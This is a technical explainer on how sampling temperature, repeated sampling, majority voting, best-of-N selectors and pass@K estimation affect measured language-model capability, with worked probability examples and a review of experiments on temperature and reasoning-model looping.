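# Choosing a sampling temperature for majority voting and best-of-N without labelled data, and what the choice does to measured language-model capability

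## How temperature and repeated sampling enter a capability score

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before writing each one, it works out how likely every candidate in its vocabulary is to come next. A small program called the decoder then picks one of them, usually at random. Sampling temperature sets how random the pick is. Whoever runs the model chooses the temperature after training, along with how many answers to draw for each question and how to settle on one of them. A score on a mathematics exam or a hacking test therefore depends on those choices as well as on the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Choosing a temperature is difficult when an evaluator draws many answers per question and has no answer key for comparing temperatures.

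### From raw scores to a drawn token

The last layer of the model produces a raw score, or logit, for each token. A function called the softmax turns logits into probabilities: it raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so that everything comes out positive and adds up to one. Temperature, written T, enters just before that. The decoder divides every logit by T, and the token with logit $z_i$ gets the probability

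$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | A (logit 2) | B (logit 1) | C (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| T = 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| T = 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

Some rows add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding. At T = 1 the decoder draws from the model's own distribution. Lower values sharpen that distribution and higher values flatten it, but the tokens' ranking by probability never changes. Token A is 7.4 times as likely as token B at T = 0.5, 2.7 times as likely at T = 1 and 1.6 times as likely at T = 2.

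An example with three tokens understates the effect, because a real vocabulary has tens of thousands, nearly all of them wrong at any given step. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "the refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". The token "light" has a probability of 98.3 percent at T = 1 and 34.4 percent at T = 3. The six tokens in the paper's table together hold about 99.9 percent at T = 1 and about 54 percent at T = 3, so the share held by the rest of the vocabulary rises from about 0.1 percent to about 46 percent.

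An answer is also a long chain of such draws. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) measured a median answer of 398 tokens on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects. If each draw had an independent 0.1 percent chance of producing a token that doesn't belong, about a third of answers that long would contain at least one. At 1 percent, 98 percent would. This is only a rough picture, because many stray tokens do no harm and models often recover from the ones that do. But it suggests why a change that looks mild in a single draw can matter a good deal over a whole answer.

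### Greedy decoding and truncation rules

As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software instead takes the top token every time, which is called greedy decoding. This gives the same or nearly the same answer on every run, so it suits reproducible tests but can't supply a varied set of answers. It also doesn't always find the most probable complete answer. If one first token has a 60 percent chance and its best continuation has a 50 percent chance, that path has a probability of 30 percent. A first token at 40 percent with a continuation at 90 percent gives 36 percent, but greedy decoding misses this path because it chooses the 60 percent token first.

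Evaluators can't always ask for greedy decoding, either. Of the 205 models catalogued in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), 33 offer no control over temperature.

Most decoders can also apply a truncation rule, which removes unlikely tokens before the draw and rescales the survivors so that they add up to one again. The case for doing so goes back to Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, who found that text drawn straight from a model's full distribution tended towards gibberish. They blamed the "unreliable tail", the mass of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often. Three rules are common:

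- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p, from Nguyen and colleagues, keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's.

Temperature can change which tokens these rules keep. In the three-token example, top-k with k = 2 removes C at any temperature, because temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens. Top-p with p = 0.9 removes C at T = 1, where A and B total 91 percent, but keeps it at T = 2, where they total 81 percent. Min-p with a fraction of 0.2 does the same, because C goes from 14 percent of A's probability to 37 percent. The top-p and min-p results assume that the decoder applies temperature first. Some software truncates first, and then both rules keep the same tokens at any temperature.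 In the rainbow sentence at T = 3, top-p leaves "light" at 38.2 percent along with many other tokens, while min-p leaves only "light" at 80.9 percent and "sunlight" at 19.1 percent. Two evaluators who both report T = 1.3 may therefore have used quite different procedures.

### Ways of turning draws into a score

The simplest measure is single-sample accuracy, the average share of sampled answers that are correct. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, had each model answer every question ten times, took the fraction correct for each question and averaged these fractions over the exam. Repeating the questions makes the estimate steadier but doesn't raise the expected score, because the ten answers are never combined.

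In majority voting, the evaluator samples N answers, ignores the working and returns the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, which many papers still call self-consistency. It needs no extra training or answer key, but the answers must be comparable. Correct solutions to a sum end in the same number, but correct programs or proofs rarely match word for word, so a plain vote over them is of little use.

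For those tasks, evaluators use best-of-N, in which they draw N answers, have a selector G score each one, and return the answer y with the highest G(y). The selector can be a set of unit tests that run a program and check its output, a proof checker, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to grade answers. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built an early version of the last in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, generating many solutions to grade-school math problems and keeping the one that a trained verifier ranked highest. The selector can also be the model's own confidence, for instance the average log-probability of the tokens it generated. These selectors differ enormously in reliability. A proof checker such as Lean's accepts only valid proofs of the statement it receives, whereas a reward model can score a fluent wrong answer above a correct one.

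Pass@K is the probability that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. This equals the accuracy of best-of-K with a selector that never errs.

Suppose a model samples five answers to one question and gets 18, 18, 26, 18 and 9. If 18 is right, single-sample accuracy is 60 percent, and the question counts as solved under both majority voting and pass@5. If 26 is right, single-sample accuracy is 20 percent and majority voting fails, but the question still counts as solved under pass@5. Best-of-5 then succeeds only if the selector picks 26.

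Estimating pass@K takes some care. An evaluator could draw exactly K answers to each question and record whether any is right, but the result would be noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead drew a larger number n (they used 200), counted the r correct ones and computed

$$\text{pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-r}{K}}{\binom{n}{K}}$$

for each question, then averaged over questions. The lower bracket counts the ways to pick K answers out of the n. The upper one counts the ways to pick K that are all wrong. Their ratio is the chance that a random handful of K contains nothing correct, and one minus that is the chance that it contains something. With ten draws, two of them correct, and K = 3, there are 120 possible handfuls, of which 56 are all wrong, so the estimate is 53 percent.

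The estimator with the brackets is unbiased. If each draw is correct with probability p, its average over many repetitions is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^K. For K = 1 it reduces to r/n, the single-sample accuracy. Substituting the observed success rate of 20 percent for p gives 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent, but this method comes out too low on average. It is equivalent to putting each answer back before picking the next, so the same wrong answer can be picked twice.

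Pass@K rewards luck where answers are easy to guess. Someone who picks at random among ten options has a pass@10 of 65 percent.

### Token-level entropy

Without an answer key an evaluator can still measure how spread out the model's probabilities are. The usual measure is entropy, which for one step is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. Token-level entropy is the average of H over the tokens of an answer. With two tokens and natural logarithms, a certain outcome has an entropy of 0, a 90/10 split has 0.33, and an even split has 0.69, the maximum. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 turns the 90/10 split into 75/25 and raises the entropy to 0.56.

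A higher temperature also raises entropy indirectly over a full answer, because an odd token early on puts the model in an unfamiliar context, where its later predictions are less certain. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, draw tokens at various temperatures but always compute entropy from the probabilities at T = 1, which isolates this indirect effect. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, compute entropy with the temperature applied, over the 1,000 likeliest tokens at each step. Their method, TURN, looks for a bend in the resulting entropy curve. Because only the second paper counts both the direct and indirect effects, the two papers' entropy figures aren't directly comparable.

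### What an answer key would be for

Choosing a temperature is tedious but straightforward when the evaluator has labelled data, meaning questions with known correct answers. The evaluator samples answers at T = 0.1, 0.2 and so on, combines them as in the real test, and keeps the temperature with the best score. The tuning questions have to be separate from the test questions, or the final score will overstate the model's capability. The search also has to be repeated for each model, task and way of combining answers. Du and colleagues object to the work this takes and to the assumption that labels exist.

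People choosing a sampling temperature often have no labelled data. A company that uses a model on its own documents may have no graded examples, and some benchmarks keep their test answers private. Wang and colleagues used test questions where labels were available, but used the development set for one commonsense benchmark.

Tests of dangerous capabilities have a different problem. Success can be checked, but there are few items. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers three sets of hacking challenges, with 40, 10 and 12 items, all scored by pass@10. A single challenge changes those scores by 2.5, 10 and 8.3 percentage points respectively. Setting aside half the items for tuning would leave very few for measurement, and the tuning half could barely distinguish a good temperature from a lucky one. All four models that Meta tested scored zero on the set of ten, and if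 a model scores zero at every temperature, a search has no basis for choosing one.

The extreme case is a benchmark of questions that nobody has answered. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 500 unsolved questions from the Stack Exchange sites, using automated screening followed by human checking. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gathered 82 unresolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics and had four of the seven models under test judge the attempts. For the strongest system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the count of solved problems ranged from 9 to 15 depending on which model judged. One could tune a temperature on such verdicts, but the result would partly reflect the judge's preferences. Each attempt could also run for up to 12 hours, so a search over ten temperatures would take a lot of compute.

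The common fallback is a default. According to La Rosa, the defaults of model vendors and inference software mostly lie between 0.6 and 1.0.

### One set of weights, several scores

A default setting may not be good enough, because the reported gaps between sampling methods are large. Wang and colleagues tested PaLM-540B, a Google model, on grade-school word problems. It scored 56.5 percent with greedy decoding and 74.4 percent with a vote over 40 answers drawn at T = 0.7. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a code model, on 164 short programming problems. It solved 37.7 percent with one draw. With 100 draws, it solved 44.5 percent when they kept the program with the highest average log-probability and 77.5 percent when they kept one that passed the unit tests.

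The widest gap comes from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), where Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, generated up to 10,000 answers per question on a set of competition-style mathematics problems. Pass@K rose from 82.9 percent at 100 draws to 98.4 percent at 10,000, while the best accuracy from voting or a reward model rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. The lower figures describe what a user without a checker would get. Pass@K counts a problem as solved if any of the draws is correct, which matters to a user only if something can find the correct answer among them.

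Those comparisons mostly vary the number of draws and the selector. Temperature alone can lower a score by as much. La Rosa found that Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points on MMLU-Pro when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, with each answer scored on its own and no truncation, though some other models' scores hardly changed.

Any such choice made when running a model is an elicitation setting if it can change the observed performance. Other examples are the prompt and the amount of reasoning the evaluator allows. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that the rate of harmful outputs observed in a safety test depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule and the sampling protocol, so changing any of these can change the rate even when the model stays the same. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, conclude that a capability claim reported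 without its elicitation settings is only a claim about a testing configuration.

That seems right, but disclosing a configuration doesn't help an evaluator choose one. Using the same temperature for every model favours whichever model happens to do best there, even though it looks fair. Meta gave each model the settings its developer recommended, which put Llama 4 Maverick at T = 0 for most tests. For the hacking challenges, with ten attempts each, Meta raised it to 1.0 to get more varied attempts. The reasoning is sound, since ten greedy attempts would mostly repeat one another. But finding out whether 1.0 serves that purpose better than 0.7 or 1.2 requires labelled data or a substitute for it.

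## What mathematics says about temperature under voting and best-of-N

Whether a higher temperature raises a score depends on how the evaluator uses the answers, and much of this follows from simple probability. For a given question and temperature, let p be the chance that a single draw is correct. The draws are independent because the decoder starts afresh each time. For single-sample accuracy, the best temperature is the one with the highest average p over all questions. Majority voting and best-of-N can favour a different temperature.

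### Pass@K and rare successes

If each draw is independently correct with probability p, all K draws fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and pass@K is one minus that. Pass@K approaches 1 as K grows, unless p is exactly zero, in which case it stays at zero. At p = 0.01, pass@K is 72 percent with 128 draws and 99 percent with 459.

In a hypothetical benchmark of two questions, the model solves the easy one with probability p = 0.95 at a low temperature and 0.80 at a higher one. On the hard question, p is 0.002 at the low temperature and 0.01 at the higher one, and the model's most common answer is wrong at both.

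| Measure | Cool | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sample accuracy | 47.6% | 40.5% |
| Pass@2 | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| Pass@3 | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| Pass@128 | 61.3% | 86.2% |
| Pass@1,000 | 93.2% | 100.0% |
| Majority voting, many draws | 50% | 50% |

The cool setting is seven points ahead on a single draw and 25 points behind at K = 128. The warm setting takes the lead at only three draws, because repetition quickly makes up for its lower accuracy on the easy question, which three warm draws all miss just 0.8 percent of the time. Its fivefold gain on the hard question continues to help for much longer. The gap peaks at about 27 points near 200 draws and then closes, since with thousands of draws even the cool setting finds the answer to the hard question.

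In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) turn this into a general rule. They define a question's hardness as the number of draws that gives a 63 percent chance of success, which is roughly 1/p when p, the chance of success on one draw, is small. With a budget of K draws, the best temperature depends mostly on the questions whose hardness is near K. Suppose K = 100 and a change of temperature doubles p on every question. The chance of success rises from 63 to 87 percent on a question that starts at p = 0.01, but only from 1 to 2 percent on one that starts at p = 0.0001, and a question at p = 0.1 was already almost certain to succeed. So a temperature tuned on single answers may be a poor choice at K = 100, because the best temperature then depends on different questions.

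Average accuracy isn't enough to predict pass@K, either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average competition problem 27 percent of the time. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96 percent of them within ten tries. It actually solves 61 percent, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Comparing two temperatures at large K therefore requires knowing how p is spread over the questions, especially at the low end.

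At a fixed temperature, only p matters in the formula. The diversity of the answers, which people often credit for the advantage of warm sampling, doesn't appear in it. If greedy decoding gets a question wrong, p is zero at T = 0. A higher temperature helps if it makes p positive, and does nothing if it only adds new wrong answers.

*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that variety improves best-of-N with a perfect selector. But the theorem concerns an additional source of variety, such as reworded prompts, and assumes that each variant performs almost as well as the original. A temperature high enough to spoil the answers breaks that assumption.

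### Voting and the most common answer

As the number of draws grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the vote ends up returning the model's most probable answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a question tends to 1 if the correct answer is the most probable one, and to 0 otherwise. The exception is an exact tie between the correct answer and one wrong answer, for which *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that accuracy tends to one half.

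As the number of votes grows, voting accuracy over a whole benchmark approaches the share of questions whose most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this the modal ceiling. Extra draws can't raise it, and on a question whose most common answer is wrong, they push voting accuracy toward 0 while pass@K approaches 1. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives a convergence rate that is exponential in the number of votes, whether the most common answer is right or wrong.

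This is why the two temperatures tie at 50 percent under voting on the two-question benchmark. At both temperatures, the correct answer leads on the easy question and trails on the hard one, so neither the 15-point loss nor the fivefold gain changes whether it wins the vote.

The correct answer doesn't need more than half the votes to win. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives an extreme example in which an answer wins with 20 percent of the votes because the other 80 percent are all different. Similar wins are common in practice. Bay and Yearick analysed a log in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, answered 500 competition problems 256 times each at T = 0.8. At least one answer was correct on 88 percent of the problems, and the accuracy of voting levelled off at 45 percent. The model was right more than half the time on only 20 percent of the problems.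 More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems where the correct answer was in a minority and the errors were scattered.

On such questions temperature can change the result through the wrong answers alone. Here are two invented cases:

| | Correct answer | Leading wrong answer | All others | Vote, many draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A, cool | 35% | 45% | 20% | Wrong |
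| Question A, warm | 36% | 30% | 34% | Right |
| Question B, cool | 36% | 30% | 34% | Right |
| Question B, warm | 37% | 41% | 22% | Wrong |

Raising the temperature increases single-sample accuracy by one point on each question and slightly increases pass@K. But the majority vote changes from wrong to right on question A, where the errors are spread across different answers, and from right to wrong on question B, where they concentrate on one answer. An evaluator who tracked only single-sample accuracy could not predict either change.

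Temperature can change which answer wins the vote, even though it never changes the order of the tokens by probability, because many different texts can end in the same answer. Suppose the first token commits the model to one of seven approaches, each of which always leads to the same result. At T = 1, one approach has a probability of 40 percent and leads to a wrong answer, while the other six have 10 percent each and lead to the correct one. The correct answer then gets 60 percent of the draws. Halving the temperature squares each probability before rescaling, which cuts the correct answer's share to 27 percent. At T = 2 its share is 75 percent. The 40 percent approach remains the likeliest token throughout, but the winning answer changes from wrong to correct as the temperature rises past about T = 0.77.

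If instead the single approach is right and the other six share one wrong answer, raising the temperature makes the majority vote wrong. If the six each give a different wrong answer, the correct answer is the most likely one at every temperature.

Real votes use a limited number of draws, which softens these reversals. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of draws needed to identify the leading answer grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is its margin over the runner-up, so halving the margin quadruples the draws needed. On question A at the warm setting, the margin is six points, and it takes roughly 500 draws for the vote to be right 95 percent of the time, provided no third answer comes close. With 40 draws, warming raises the chance of a correct vote from about 24 to 68 percent, compared with 0 to 100 percent with unlimited draws.

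When a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, adding votes can also raise accuracy at first and then lower it. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model is right 85 percent of the time on half the questions and 45 percent on the rest. Single-sample accuracy is 65 percent. Majority voting raises it to 69 percent with five samples, but accuracy falls to about 58 percent with 101 and approaches 50 percent as the number of samples grows. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) analyses such curves of accuracy against number of votes, including some that change direction infinitely often.

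A vote over one or two samples, with ties broken at random, has exactly the same accuracy as a single sample. The best temperature for a small vote should therefore be close to the best temperature for single answers. It becomes the temperature at which the correct answer is the most likely one on the largest number of questions only when there are many votes.

### Selectors that make mistakes

The pass@K figures assume a selector that never errs. With one that does, the arithmetic is harsh when correct answers are rare.

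On the hard question at the warm setting, p = 0.01, so 10,000 draws give 100 correct answers and 9,900 wrong ones. A selector that accepts every correct answer and 2 percent of the wrong ones accepts all 100 correct answers and 198 wrong ones. About a third of the 298 accepted answers are therefore correct, and drawing another 10,000 doesn't change that proportion.

Iyengar gives the exact formula for a system that submits one of the accepted answers at random. Let a be the chance that a draw is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. Then

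$$\text{success} = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

The bracket is the chance that the selector accepts at least one draw, and a/s is the share of accepted answers that are correct. As N grows, the bracket approaches 1, so accuracy rises toward a ceiling of a/s. In the example, the ceiling is 33.6 percent, and 128 draws reach 32.9 percent. A perfect selector would reach 72.4 percent with the same draws.

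The possible gain from a warm setting depends on this ceiling. The next table shows the two-question benchmark again, with 128 draws per question and three selectors. For both questions, the last row uses rates that Iyengar measured for language models judging mathematics answers.

| Selector | Cool | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 61.3% | 86.2% |
| Accepts all correct and 2% of wrong answers | 54.2% | 66.2% |
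| Accepts 93% of correct and 51% of wrong answers | 48.8% | 44.9% |

The 2 percent error rate halves the advantage of the warm setting, and the lenient judge reverses it. With a perfect selector, the drop from 0.95 to 0.80 on the easy question did not reduce accuracy, because 128 draws were certain to include a correct answer for the selector to find. The lenient judge accepts half of the extra wrong answers, so the ceiling on accuracy for that question falls from 97 to 88 percent. On the hard question, the ceiling rises only from 0.4 to 1.8 percent. More draws cannot raise these ceilings, so more diversity can fail to help even though it makes a correct answer more likely to appear.

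Asking the judges for repeated verdicts doesn't fix the problems with the higher temperature. When Iyengar replaced a judge's single verdict with the majority of nine verdicts, acceptance of correct answers rose from 93 to 96 percent and acceptance of wrong ones from 51 to 53 percent. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Extra verdicts did help on a set of hard science questions, so their benefit depends on the kind of mistake.

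The ceiling depends on two ratios. The odds that an accepted answer is right are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{share of correct answers accepted}}{\text{share of wrong answers accepted}}$$

Raising the temperature on the hard question multiplies the first ratio by five, but the gain would vanish if the selector accepted 10 percent of the wrong answers at that temperature instead of 2 percent. This is plausible because the acceptance rate depends on what the wrong answers are like. Iyengar found that the unit tests of one programming benchmark passed 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. A higher temperature also changes the wrong answers. The selector will reject a larger share of them if the added ones are mostly gibberish, and may reject a smaller share if they contain subtle mistakes.

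Selectors also do the most harm on hard questions. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, model a system that keeps drawing until a program passes its tests, with rates taken from Llama-3.1-8B on short programming problems. On each attempt, the model has a 0.87 probability of solving a task for 58 percent of the tasks and a 0.13 probability for the rest, and the tests pass a quarter of the wrong programs. On the first attempt, the system accepts a correct program on 56 percent of tasks and a wrong one on 11 percent. On the third, it adds correct programs on 2.8 percent of tasks and wrong ones on 3.9 percent, since nearly all the tasks still open are hard. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. Sampling at a higher temperature is supposed to help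 on later attempts at hard tasks, where an accepted program is least likely to be correct.

Many systems submit the top-scoring answer instead of any accepted one. Iyengar shows that success then converges to the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores. Suppose 30 percent of draws are correct, and a reward model sorts answers into three bands:

| Score band | Share of correct answers | Share of wrong answers |
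|---|---|---|
| High | 1% | 2% |
| Middle | 79% | 20% |
| Low | 20% | 78% |

This reward model is useful on the whole, but most of the answers it scores highest are wrong. Best-of-5 raises accuracy from 30 to 55 percent, since the winner usually comes from the middle band. Best-of-100 gives 26 percent, because that many samples usually include at least one of the highest-scoring answers. If a higher temperature produced more of these wrong but high-scoring answers, accuracy would start to fall at a smaller N. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) reports that harder problems tend to do best with both more samples and a higher temperature, but this need not hold for a reward model like this one.

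### What the formulas leave open

All of these results take p as given at each temperature. In principle, the softmax determines p at temperature T, because p is the total probability of all texts that end in a correct answer, and each text's probability is the product of its token probabilities at T. Nobody can compute that total for a real model, because there are too many possible texts and each token's probability depends on everything before it.

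The value of p is easy to predict only at the extremes of temperature. As T approaches zero, the model almost always gives its greedy answer, so p approaches 0 or 1. At very high temperatures, all tokens become about equally likely, so p falls close to zero unless the answer is very short.

The softmax doesn't guarantee that p rises to a single peak and then falls as the temperature increases. Suppose the most likely approach, at 40 percent, is right, the next, at 35 percent, is wrong, and ten others at 2.5 percent each are right. Then p is 100 percent at T = 0, 58 percent at T = 0.5, 65 percent at T = 1 and 79 percent at T = 2. Orly and colleagues report that p does have a single peak for nearly all the questions they measured, but someone would have to check this again for other models and questions.

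Voting requires still more information, because the wrong answers matter as well as p. Bay and Yearick predict that settings that spread the answers out more will have a higher voting ceiling. They specify a test, with at least 200 problems and 256 attempts per problem at each of several settings, but haven't run it. They derive the prediction from their ceiling result, but it doesn't seem to follow. In the example with seven approaches, moving from T = 0.5 to T = 1 spreads the answers out and corrects the vote. Swapping the labels leaves the spread the same, but the vote ends up wrong.

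Those two versions also show a limit on choosing a temperature without labelled data. They differ only in the answer key. At every temperature they produce the same texts with the same probabilities, so their vote shares and token-level entropy are identical. A rule that uses only the model's outputs must therefore give the same temperature for both, and whether that temperature is above or below 0.77, the vote will be wrong on one of them. Such a rule can still work well on average, but only if real models' errors spread out or concentrate in some regular way as the temperature rises, which has to be tested by experiment.

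## Experiments that draw one answer per question

The formulas for voting and best-of-N assume a known p, the chance that a single draw is correct. The most common temperature experiments measure the average of p across questions, called single-sample accuracy, at several temperatures. Some of them found almost no difference in accuracy between temperatures from 0 to 1, and these results are the main evidence for the view that temperature hardly matters.

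### Flat averages between 0 and 1

In 2024, Renze and Guven tested nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 2, on 100 multiple-choice questions, ten from each of ten existing tests in subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. Each model answered every question ten times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 11,000 answers per model. No model showed a statistically significant difference in accuracy between temperatures. Renze and Guven also tested GPT-3.5 on the same exam with five styles of prompt, and then on a larger exam of 1,000 questions, and again found no significant difference between temperatures overall.

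They tested only GPT-3.5 above T = 1, using the small exam. The model's accuracy fell quickly and reached zero at around T = 1.6, where the text was incoherent. They recommended T = 0 for problem solving because it makes results easier to reproduce and, on their evidence, does not lower accuracy.

How much "no significant difference" means depends on what the test could have detected. Renze and Guven used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which treats the scores at each temperature as if they came from separate sets of questions. The questions were the same each time, so the test treated the large differences in difficulty between them as noise. Suppose a model gets 70 percent right overall and almost every question is either always right or always wrong, which is roughly the pattern they saw. With 100 questions, accuracy would have to fall steadily by almost 20 points between T = 0 and T = 1 for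 the change to be significant. With 1,000 questions, it would have to fall by about 6 points. A test that compared each question's scores across temperatures would have been more sensitive.

But the real differences were probably much smaller than 20 points. On the same assumptions, the reported test statistics imply that for seven of the nine models, accuracy at a given temperature was typically within three points of the model's overall average. So the finding is reasonably well supported for these models on these questions. The clearest exception was Llama 2 7B, which did no better than guessing and gave 39 percent of its answers in the wrong format.

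None of the nine was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out long working before it answers. But some work with newer models has found similar results. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano at T = 0, 0.35 and 0.7 on arithmetic puzzles, science problems and sonnet writing. They used three procedures that call the model many times before giving one final answer, for instance by searching a tree of partial solutions. Average scores changed only slightly.

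*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) compared T = 0 with the vendor's recommended temperature for 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. No model differed significantly between the two settings, and the models' rankings were almost identical, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 on the two scales measured. This evidence is limited because GYROval is a questionnaire about cultural values. Each item offers two defensible choices and has no correct answer, so the result concerns the stability of a model's preferences, not its accuracy. Each scale also has only 112 items, whereas Didenko and colleagues note that detecting a shift of three points typically takes about 1,000.

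### Differences by ability and model size

Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, tested a wider range of temperatures and tasks. They ran 12 open models at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9, asking each question three times, and grouped the models into small (1 to 4 billion parameters), medium (6 to 13 billion) and large (40 to 80 billion). The table gives each group's largest relative variation in score across temperatures.

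| Ability | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 192% | 163% | 77% |
| Creative writing | 187% | 155% | 82% |
| Following instructions | 155% | 117% | 22% |
| Summarisation | 154% | 89% | 4% |
| Causal reasoning | 146% | 49% | 19% |
| Learning from examples in the prompt | 122% | 56% | 20% |

Most of this is consistent with the flat averages, because the biggest drops came above T = 1. Instruction-following scores barely changed up to T = 1 and then fell abruptly. The fall came between 1.0 and 1.3 for small models, between 1.3 and 1.6 for medium ones and between 1.6 and 1.9 for large ones. Li and colleagues call the point of collapse the "mutation temperature". Llama-3.1-8B's 38-point drop between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3 in La Rosa's experiment fits this pattern. Li and colleagues used top-p with p = 0.9, and the same models might collapse at lower temperatures without it.

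Higher temperatures didn't always lower the score. Medium and large models wrote their best-rated stories at T = 1.3 and also did slightly better on causal reasoning at that temperature, while translation was best near zero. But GPT-3.5 graded both the stories and the causal reasoning, and it's hard to know how accurate its grades were.

Li and colleagues then used their results to choose temperatures for new prompts. A small classifier predicted which of the six abilities a prompt called for, and they used the temperature at which the model had scored best on that ability. This requires labels for the original six abilities but not for the new task. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the method raised Llama-3.2-1B's score from 19.6 percent at T = 1 to 50.0 percent, which is about what random guessing would score because the test has two possible answers. The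 low score at T = 1 suggests that many of the answers were unusable, and the new temperature may simply have produced random answers in the right format. Averaged over three tests, the method added about one point to the score of an 8-billion-parameter model and nothing to that of the largest model they tried.

### Why reasoning models loop at low temperature

Too low a temperature can also reduce the accuracy of reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, ran several open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students. At low temperatures, all of them sometimes got stuck repeating the same text in their working. Smaller models looped more than larger ones from the same family, and most models looped more on harder problems. Models trained to imitate the output of a stronger "teacher" model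 looped far more than the teacher. For example, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its greedy answers, while its teacher barely looped. According to Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, model providers usually recommend temperatures from 0.6 to 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid such loops.

Pipis and colleagues trace the loops to small errors in what the model has learned. These errors are correlated over time, so a model that gives an unhelpful step slightly too much probability will tend to do so again when it returns to a similar point. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable step, so it will pick the unhelpful one even if the model prefers it only slightly.

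Suppose a model has finished a calculation and can either recheck it, with a probability of 40 percent, or move on in one of two ways, with a probability of 30 percent each. Moving on has a total probability of 60 percent, but greedy decoding picks the recheck because it is the most probable single option. After the recheck, the model faces almost the same choice, and greedy decoding picks the recheck again.

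| Temperature | Chance of rechecking each time | Chance of ten rechecks in a row |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 100% | 100% |
| T = 0.1 | 90% | 34% |
| T = 0.6 | 45% | 0.03% |
| T = 1 | 40% | 0.01% |

The example assumes that the probabilities stay the same on every pass. In a real model, the repeated text becomes part of the context and can make further repetition more likely, so a temperature of 0.6 might not be enough to escape the loop.

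A loop has no natural end, so it continues until the output reaches the evaluator's length limit. If the model hasn't given a final answer by then, there is nothing to grade and the question counts as wrong, even if the model knew enough to solve it. Sometimes the model has already found an answer and keeps checking it until it runs out of tokens.

A higher token limit helps a model that needs more tokens to reach an answer, but not one that is stuck. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas et al., 2026) compared limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens on a set of graduate-level science questions. The reasoning model Qwen3-32B became more accurate as the limit rose. A copy compressed from 16 bits per weight to 2 wrote much longer answers but gained almost no accuracy. Renze and Guven point out that length limits can also lower scores at high temperatures, because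 answers get much longer as the text becomes more random.

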